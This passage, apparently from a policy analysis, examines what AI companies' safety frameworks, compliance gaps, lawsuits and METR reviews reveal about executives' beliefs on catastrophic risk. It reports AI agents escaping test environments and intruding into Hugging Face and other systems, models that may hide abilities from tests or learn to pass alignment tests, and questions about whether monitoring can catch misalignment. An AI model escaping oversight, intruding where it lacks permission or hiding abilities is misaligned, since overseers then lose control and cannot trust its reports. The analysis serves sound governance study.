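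Collman and colleagues draw a conclusion about belief from five frameworks as a whole: OpenAI's from December 2023, and Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's, Meta's and xAI's from early 2025. They wrote in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, though the views are their own.

They argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because later users may bring the ability out or the model may hide it. A list of foreseeable dangers will also miss some. None of the five frameworks provided for estimating the risk left by tests that miss an ability, safeguards that fail and dangers nobody foresaw. They argue that by going ahead anyway, companies treat this risk as acceptably small, which the evidence doesn't support.

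To show the overconfidence, they insert the words they think are missing. For example, they write that Google DeepMind should have referred to models that "we assess to" pose severe risks, rather than models that pose them. Google DeepMind's later versions include some similar qualifications, such as "a model for which the risk assessment indicates". But most technical standards omit such phrases for brevity, so their absence is weak evidence that anyone at the company confused a test result with the truth.

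Whether the argument is about belief or policy depends on what happens after a model passes its tests. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind would "deem" a model's severe risk acceptable if its assessment found that the model had reached no threshold. Suppose that 20 in every 100 new models have a dangerous ability, and that tests catch 18 of those and never flag a harmless one. The other 2 pass along with the 80 harmless models, so a model that passes has a 2 in 82 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.4%. Under the policy, this risk is acceptable. An executive can know the figure, dislike it and still sign the policy, because they can accept a premise, in Cohen's sense, without fully believing it.

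The argument therefore works mainly as a criticism of policy. Drawing a conclusion about executives' beliefs from it requires assuming that they would approve such a rule only if they thought the remaining risk was low. Collman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that leaders may instead believe their work reduces risk overall in the current environment. An executive who expected reckless competitors to build the same technology anyway could accept a large risk for that reason without being overconfident.

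They suspect that an honest estimate would discourage investors and alarm policymakers, but they say they can only guess at the mixture of "honest mistakes, habitual practices, motivated reasoning, cynical craft, or other causes". These causes imply very different beliefs, since a chief executive making an honest mistake thinks the company is safe and a cynical one may not.

Their proposed remedy would be more useful than their diagnosis for learning what executives believe. They want companies to publish estimates of total risk, of how reliable their safeguards are and of how much risk the companies would accept. Even a guess would satisfy them, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe from unforeseen causes. Companies could still choose these figures strategically, but executives would find it harder to claim later that they had believed something else.

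### The most informative signs

The best textual evidence is a difference in how one company treats two risks. Legal caution, templates and weak models usually affect a whole document, so they explain such differences less well. For models that could help with cyberattacks, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework recommends a security level just above 2 and states that the burden on innovation of anything higher is "likely not warranted". For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommends level 4 despite "substantial innovation costs" and warns that the consequences of theft "could be catastrophic". No law set these levels, so they suggest that the people who approved the text worry more about runaway AI research than about cyberattacks. However, the company recommends level 4 for the whole industry and leaves itself room to apply a lower level.

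| Sign in the text | What it suggests | Strength | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One risk gets costlier safeguards than another, and no rule requires it | Worry about that risk | Fairly strong | A recommendation may not bind the company |
| The company gives a written reason for dismissing a risk | Little worry about it | Fairly strong | Poor evidence is compatible with real danger |
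| Wording becomes firmer for one risk only | Growing worry | Moderate | New laws or more capable models |
| A measurable threshold disappears without a reason | Little worry | Weak | It also reduces legal risk |
| A risk is missing without explanation | Little worry | Weak | Nobody may know how to measure it |
| "May" appears throughout | Almost nothing | Very weak | Lawyers hedge whole documents |
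| Competitors' models count in decisions | Almost nothing | Very weak | Worried and unworried leaders both want the option |

Adding up many weak signs can mislead if they aren't independent. Suppose a "may" is 0.9 times as likely to appear in a framework when the company's leaders are worried as when they are unworried. Twenty independent uses would have a combined likelihood ratio of 0.9^20, or about 0.12, which would be strong evidence that the leaders were unworried. But if one lawyer added all twenty in a single round of edits, they count as one piece of evidence, and the ratio is still about 0.9.

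## Do companies do what their frameworks say, and what would a gap prove?

When a company breaks its own safety framework, that doesn't necessarily show that its leaders never believed in the danger. Sociologists have found similar gaps between policy and practice in schools, hospitals and large corporations, and they mostly explain them without asking what anyone believed. Conduct can still seem like better evidence of belief than the framework itself, because a company can reword a framework quickly, whereas changing how it tests and releases models takes time and money.

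### Policies that organisations adopt but don't carry out

The classic explanation comes from John Meyer and Brian Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, plans and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These formal structures bring legitimacy, and with it funding and protection from criticism, whether or not they help with the work. When the official rules conflict with what the work requires, the organisation keeps the rules but separates them from the work, which they called decoupling. Managers keep goals vague, leave the details to professionals and avoid close inspection. Meyer and Rowan described the formal structure as myth and ceremony, but their account doesn't require anyone to be cynical. A head teacher could sincerely believe in a curriculum that the school's teachers ignore.

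Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell's *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of gap. In a gap between policy and practice, an organisation adopts a rule but doesn't follow it. In a gap between means and ends, the organisation follows the rule, but the rule does little for its stated purpose. Bromley and Powell expected the second kind to become more common as outside monitoring increased, because an auditor can more easily check whether a company carried out a procedure than whether the procedure worked.

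An AI company that promises to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, and then skips the tests, has a gap between policy and practice. If it runs every test but the tests can't detect a model that hides its abilities, the gap is between means and ends. Its executives could then follow the framework fully and still have no good reason to feel safe.

In *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001), James Westphal and Edward Zajac compared the share buybacks that large US corporations announced in the 1980s and early 1990s with what each company later bought. Investors were pressing companies to return spare cash through buybacks, which leave executives with less money to control. But announcing a buyback programme doesn't oblige a company to buy any shares.

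Companies were more likely to announce a share buyback programme and not carry it out when the chief executive had more power over the board, when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had done the same, and when they had earlier adopted another policy without using it. None of these factors is an opinion about whether buybacks are good for shareholders. In a 1998 study of executive incentive plans, the same two researchers found that announcing a plan raised the share price even at companies that did not go on to use it, so executives could get much of the reward for a policy without the expense.

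If a company has a safety framework, these results suggest asking whether its board can overrule the chief executive and whether its directors have seen other companies ignore a policy without consequences.

### What companies promised the White House

The broadest evidence on whether AI companies keep their safety promises comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored sixteen companies on eight promises to the Biden administration. Fifteen of the companies made the promises in 2023, before most frameworks existed, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included having experts test models adversarially, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do.

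Wang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the commitments, and scored all sixteen companies on each, making 480 decisions. They used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports, and ran an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its publications showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

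The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), and Apple lowest, at 13% (four indicators). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero means that the search found no public evidence, and for most of the commitments the companies had never promised to publish any. The figures therefore don't show that companies kept about half their promises. Weight security is the best example of the problem. Its average score was 17%, or eight of the 48 points that sixteen companies could have earned on its three indicators. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight between them. Some of the other companies hardly develop models themselves, and any company has a good reason not to reveal its defences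 to potential thieves.

A score of 1 can mislead too, because a company may have promised only what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report whether a commitment changed their behaviour. Without that information, a high score is weak evidence that leaders took on any burden because they were concerned about risk.

### Missing and late reports

Outsiders can check whether a company has published something. The most discussed case is Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025 without a model card, the equivalent of a system card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card on 20 August, six weeks after the release.

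| Company | Model | What the company published | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | A model card six weeks after release | Its adviser said that it had run the tests |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A model card about three weeks after release | The first release was experimental |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No separate system card | The model was not at the frontier |

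In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments in its handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The commitments ask companies to be open about how they carry them out but set no deadline, so it is debatable whether publishing the model card three weeks after release broke them.

Competition only partly explains a late model card. Testing a model takes time that a company in a race may not want to spend, but writing up finished tests takes little. If xAI had already run its tests, as Hendrycks said, competition is a poor explanation for a six-week delay. The delay suggests that xAI's leaders did not much mind whether outsiders could check their work. It doesn't show whether they feared a catastrophe, because an executive who had seen reassuring results could be very worried about AI in general and still see no urgency in publishing them.

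Some gaps are too small to interpret. For example, Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days later than its policy allowed.

### Alleged breaches of California's law

After SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a company that broke its framework could also be breaking the law. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing so by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the model as the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that the framework required special safeguards against misalignment at that level and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026).

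OpenAI answered that a model needed those safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company said its tests of this model had found none. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for autonomous work.

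Whether there was a gap depends on how one reads a sentence OpenAI wrote. If Calvin's reading is right, the people who approved the release chose an interpretation that let them go ahead. But someone who dreaded AI cyberattacks might have chosen the same interpretation if they thought this model couldn't act alone.

In September, the Midas Project made a second accusation, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments for its Astra models, though it had committed to publishing such assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). The law firm O'Melveny notes that SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessment with each new frontier model. This accusation is therefore easier to settle than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because it depends on whether OpenAI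 published a summary.

In response to the February accusation, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation. It acted openly only after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the incident and said that the office was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

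California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack, which may be one reason for the omission. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, considers the law's narrowness a mistake.

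Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about how closely it monitored its experiments. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If a court counted only 80 incidents, that would come to:

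80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count many more violations, such as one for each customer OpenAI misled, and the state also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged practices. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

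Four civil-society groups, including Public Citizen, are bringing a broader suit. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies, and alleges that their models carried out a series of unauthorised intrusions. No court has yet tested the allegations in these suits.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 when California was considering it. After the hack, it asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The hack may have alarmed its leaders. They may also have expected tougher rules anyway and preferred to help write them.

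### What METR found at Anthropic

Lawsuits mostly concern things that have already gone wrong. In its reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports, METR instead examines whether the company has good grounds for what it writes in the documents its policy calls for.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The argument is a chain of claims with likelihoods given in words. The models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. They are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has failed to notice. If they did, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. These phrases are much closer to probabilities than the wording in most frameworks.

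In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to the company's comments.

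Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the training meant to give the models good values. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

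Anthropic wrote the report that its policy required, but outsiders who read it doubted that its methods could achieve their purpose. They still agreed that the risk was low, because they thought present models were weak. If that is the reason, the risk will rise as models improve, which limits what the "low" rating reveals about executives' beliefs. An executive could sincerely approve it in August 2026 and privately expect serious danger within two years.

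METR's other reviews in 2026 follow a similar pattern.

| METR's review | Subject | What METR could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but the report's evidence inadequate to establish it |
| October | Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Risk low, mainly because of limited capability |
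| November | Automated research, August report | The internal report and extensive non-public data | Risk low, but models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

In its May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion without other evidence. By then the model had been public for some time, and no one had reported that it had automated a key field of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it "plausible" that the models had crossed the early warning line by July. Two well-informed parties could thus see much of the same evidence and be unsure whether the company had reached the point where its own policy calls for more.

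The August report also contains admissions of lapses. Mowshowitz's blog post about it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists several, including training a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and leaving unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Ranking companies by their known lapses would place a company that reports them below one that doesn't, even though the first may be more careful.

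### What a broken policy would prove

Even if an outsider established that a company broke its framework, this would not prove whether its leaders were worried about catastrophic risk. Worried and unworried leaders alike could break a framework or follow it.

| | The company follows its policy | The company breaks its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders are worried | They think the precautions are worth the cost | A rival is about to release a similar model, or staff failed to do what leaders wanted |
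| Leaders are unworried | Lawyers fear a lawsuit, or customers expect compliance | They see no danger that would justify the cost |

How much a breach reveals depends on how much pressure the company was under. In an invented example, a framework requires an extra month of testing before release. A worried chief executive thinks skipping the tests carries a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the company $20 billion, an expected loss of $200 million. An unworried one puts the chance at 0.01%, an expected loss of $2 million. Skipping the tests also carries an expected penalty in fines, lawsuits and lost reputation. Each executive runs the tests if the delay costs less than the expected loss from a disaster plus the expected penalty.

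| Situation | Cost of delay | Expected penalty | Worried executive | Unworried executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival, weak enforcement | $100m | $10m | Tests (skipping would cost $210m) | Skips ($12m) |
| Close rival, weak enforcement | $300m | $10m | Skips ($210m) | Skips ($12m) |
| No close rival, strong enforcement | $100m | $150m | Tests ($350m) | Tests ($152m) |
| Close rival, strong enforcement | $300m | $150m | Tests ($350m) | Skips ($152m) |

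Competition makes a worried executive behave exactly like an unworried one when a rival is close and enforcement is weak. When no rival is close and enforcement is strong, the unworried executive behaves like the worried one out of legal caution. The likelihood ratio is 1 in both situations, so a reader can't infer the executive's beliefs from the behavior.

A reader who thought the four situations equally likely would expect a breach from 25% of worried executives and 75% of unworried ones. A breach would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/3 for worry, so a 50% estimate that the executives are worried would fall to 25%. That is a moderate change, and a reader who knows something about the company's circumstances should often make a smaller one. Most of the missing reports date from 2025, when the leading companies were competing closely and SB 53 was not yet in force. Breaches under those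 conditions are weak evidence of what executives believe, unless the neglected step was easy, such as publishing a finished model card.

Compliance under the same conditions would reveal more. With a close rival and weak enforcement, a company would run the tests only if its expected loss from a disaster exceeded $290 million. If the disaster would cost $20 billion, that means a probability above 1.45%. If a company gives up a large lead in sales to follow a policy that nobody enforces, its leaders are probably worried about a disaster, unless they expect some other benefit, such as the loyalty of their researchers.

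The example assumes that the chief executive knew about the choice and made it, which often isn't the case. OpenAI says it learned of the July intrusion from Hugging Face, days after the intrusion began. An executive who doesn't know that agents have escaped a test environment hasn't made any decision about them, so the escape itself isn't evidence of the executive's beliefs. Earlier decisions about how much to spend on monitoring are better evidence, as is what the company did once it knew.

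The suit against OpenAI also shows that the same gap can support opposite conclusions about belief. A cynical reader would argue that OpenAI's leaders neglected their safeguards because they never took the danger seriously. Bonta argues almost the opposite. He alleges that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew its models were dangerous and still tested them without adequate protection. He attributes this to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. On his account, the leaders believed in the danger but didn't act on that belief, a possibility that the table of rival pressures allows for and the cynical reading overlooks.

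### When practice is stricter than the text

Companies sometimes do more than their frameworks require. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported by September 2026 slowing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to improve safety. OpenAI's framework required it to slow work on Astra. In February, Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause. Its remaining promise doesn't seem to have required a similar slowdown, since it applies only when Anthropic has no close competitor.

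Anthropic slowed its training after deleting the pledge, which fits better with leaders who wanted the option of slowing down without being bound to use it than with leaders who no longer cared. But the company had its own run of security incidents to answer for, and it might have slowed training to reassure customers and regulators.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a longer list of expensive choices that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew up in October in reply to criticism from Calvin. The list includes very strict filters on biological questions, the delay of Mythos, support for export controls and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Several have little to do with anything in a framework. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices cost Anthropic a great deal, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

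Companies also have a legal reason to promise less than they do, since SB 53 penalises only those that fall short of their frameworks. If a company usually finishes its tests in 30 days but sometimes needs 80, a sensible lawyer would probably have it promise 90. A reader who saw that the company usually tests three times as fast as promised might mistake this legal caution for alarm among its executives.

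Small margins of this kind therefore provide almost no evidence. Expensive extra precautions are better evidence, particularly if the company takes them before an incident and doesn't advertise them. However, outsiders are least likely to hear about precautions that a company doesn't advertise.

### What a compliance review could find

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that companies let an outside party check whether they follow their own policies. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews, and Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028. The paper distinguishes a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way a company applies it are good enough to control the risk. In Bromley and Powell's terms, a compliance review checks for a gap between policy and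 practice, and an adequacy review checks for one between means and ends.

The proposal sorts the material a reviewer might examine into four kinds. The last column below adds what each kind could reveal about a company's leaders.

| Material | Examples | What it could show about compliance | What it could show about leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Public documents, organisation charts | Whether the required roles and committees exist | Who had the authority to decide |
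| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | Whether staff recorded each required step | What information reached them |
| Operational | Staff interviews, outside inquiries | Whether staff follow the procedures in practice | Whether they overruled warnings |
| Technical | Monitoring systems, code | Whether the safeguards actually run | Very little directly |

A thorough review could thus show whether a chief executive knew about a missed test when releasing a model, and whether the recorded reason for the release was a rival's launch date or doubt about the danger. But even if the review finds that the chief executive approved an early release, the probability they assigned to the danger may not be written down anywhere.

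Reviews also have practical limits. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer, and that reviewers can leak what they see. One study they cite counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to restrict access, but the same restrictions can hide embarrassing facts.

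METR's access to Anthropic has varied widely. For a 2025 review of the company's report on sabotage by its models, METR saw unredacted drafts and got more evidence in writing and in conversation. The October 2026 reviewers had only the internal report. In November, a separate METR team with far more access published its conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's judgement partly on trust.

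In September, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators such as METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time, and METR itself acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. The comparison with banking seems too generous, because a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. But METR has published several conclusions that Anthropic probably disliked, so its dependence on the company has not made it a mouthpiece.

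Cotra argues that there is a more basic difficulty, which is that auditors need definite claims and agreed ways to test them, and neither exists yet for loss of control. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests. Until better methods exist, a compliance review in this area can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised on schedule, but not whether the results gave its leaders any reason to feel reassured.

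The depth of a review matters at least as much as whether one takes place. In the most modest version Homewood and colleagues describe, one of the big accounting firms looks only at structural material, and the company announces that a review occurred. Such a reviewer could confirm that the company has a safety committee but could not find out whether the chief executive listens to it.

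## What does it show that Anthropic wrote two documents?

Most companies combine what the law requires and what they would have written anyway in one document, so outsiders have to guess which is which. Anthropic has kept them apart since December 2025. It wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other rules, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. When it announced the new framework, Anthropic said the voluntary policy reflects what it believes "best practices should be", even where that differs from the law. If so, risks that appear only in the compliance framework are probably there because of a rule, while those that appear only in the voluntary policy are there because somebody at Anthropic wanted to include them.

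### Two lists of risks

Anthropic (2026) summarised both documents on its transparency page in July. The table compares them, using version 3.4 of the voluntary policy, which took effect that month and was still current in early December.

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes, with separate thresholds for known and novel weapons |
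| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | No threshold |
| Sabotage and loss of control | Yes | Yes, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings |
| Automated research | Not listed as a category | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | No |
| If Anthropic breaks a promise | The state can seek a penalty | Mainly embarrassment |
| Earlier versions | A list of changes, but Anthropic has withdrawn the old texts | All public, most with marked-up comparisons |

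Anthropic's December announcement did not list harmful manipulation as a risk, but the July summary did. The EU code names this risk and SB 53 does not, so Anthropic most likely added it for European regulators. During the same months, the company published five versions of its voluntary policy without adding manipulation. A reader who saw only the compliance framework might have concluded that Anthropic's leaders had started to believe manipulation could cause a catastrophe.

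No rule names automated AI research as a separate catastrophic risk, but Anthropic gives it the longest entry in its voluntary policy because fast progress in AI research could bring on all the other dangers very quickly.

The voluntary policy's lack of a threshold for cyberattacks is harder to explain. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April because of its hacking abilities, and in June Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules under which developers would test for catastrophic risks, including offensive cyber operations. No law required either step. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund noted that the February rewrite of the policy removed references to cyber operations and to radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. They suggested that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

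Anthropic's voluntary policy and SB 53 define catastrophic risk differently. The policy uses the term for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", while the law's definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A cyberattack that shut down a region's hospitals could easily meet the legal definition and fall far short of Anthropic's own. So Anthropic may worry a great deal about a risk that even its voluntary policy leaves out.

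### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

The voluntary policy also separates what Anthropic plans to do, whatever its competitors do, from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
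| Novel weapons, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend those protections to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded expert teams, probably with security against state hackers |
| Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Report on models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
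| Automated research | Fund ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test models' alignment and publish the findings | Make a strong argument covering outside users, thieves, malicious staff and the models themselves |

For known weapons and for misaligned systems, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation, though it won't guarantee this. For novel weapons, it states no such expectation. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk. So the people who approved the policy seem to doubt that Anthropic could contain the two more advanced dangers by itself. Frameworks seldom reveal beliefs about safeguards. This doubt is unflattering to Anthropic, but not entirely against its interests, because it supports the company's case for regulation.

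### How version 3.0 changed the policy

Earlier versions of the policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3, which mainly protects against people with modest resources who want chemical or biological weapons. It left the higher levels largely undefined. If a model was about to need safeguards that Anthropic didn't have, the company was to pause.

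Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pause commitment and moved the most demanding standards into the recommendations for the industry. It also introduced the regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished this in October, almost three months early.

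Anthropic gave ambiguous test results as one reason for the rewrite. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments to act, but this evidence was too weak.

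The political climate made persuasion even harder, since governments had come to put competitiveness and growth first. Some safeguards were also more than any company could achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

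These reasons all involve competition. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic gave up the pledge in anticipation of this situation, which it acknowledged had not yet arisen.

The timing of version 3.0 gives sceptics some support. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic may have made the change because a model was about to reach the threshold. But the rewrite had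 been under discussion for about a year, and Anthropic had already chosen to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which partly overlapped with the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required.

### Why a costly promise can distort the reported risk

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, led the work on version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his own views, Karnofsky (2026) argued that the old promise had put pressure on the people assessing the models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. This could have been extremely damaging to the company and, in his view, would have done little for the public. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were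 on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions because of it. But the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross these thresholds within two years, so the pressure was likely to grow.

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose that declaring a threshold crossed saves the company $2 billion in expected losses if the model really is dangerous, and nothing if it isn't. Staff who weigh only the company's costs will make the declaration when

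probability that the model is dangerous × $2 billion > cost of declaring it.

| What the declaration triggers | Cost | Staff declare the threshold crossed above | "Not crossed" means | "Crossed" means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra report | $10 million | 0.5% | Below 0.5% | Anything from 0.5% to 100% |
| A long pause | $1.5 billion | 75% | Anything from 0% to 75% | Above 75% |

If staff think there is a 40% chance that the model is dangerous, they will say it has crossed the threshold when that requires a report and deny it when that requires a pause, even though their belief is the same. As Karnofsky argues, an outsider can therefore learn almost nothing from a reassuring finding if crossing the threshold would have required a pause.

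The table also shows a drawback of his solution. When a declaration has milder consequences for the company, reassurance becomes more credible but alarm becomes less so. Risk Reports avoid part of this problem, because a report can describe a risk as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely" without triggering a pause. But executives still have a mild incentive to find that the industry-wide risk is low, because otherwise they may need an extra analysis and approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to go ahead.

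Anthropic's record fits the argument fairly well. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out the danger. Karnofsky wrote that nine months later the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a randomised trial. Anthropic was willing to act on weak evidence when the burden of the safeguards was manageable.

### What changed after February

Four smaller revisions followed. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic could pause even when the policy didn't require it. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for novel weapons, and it is hard to tell whether the new threshold is stricter or looser. It requires only harm comparable to that of COVID-19, while version 3.0 had referred to harm "far beyond"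 that. But a model now has to substitute for one of a few hundred leading specialists, while before it only had to give expert teams significant help.

Anthropic revised the threshold for automated AI research twice. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The policy explains the doubling with an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Twice the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

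9 × 9 = 81 times.

Version 3.4, in July, clarified that only the overall rate of progress counts toward the threshold. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools restored it to that rate, the threshold would not be met, even though AI had doubled the pace. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. A critic could reply that this lets a company hand over much of its research to AI without meeting the threshold.

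In November Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced the change through the company's filings for its planned share sale. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and announced in an amendment of 10 November that it had. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In a system card dated 9 November, Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

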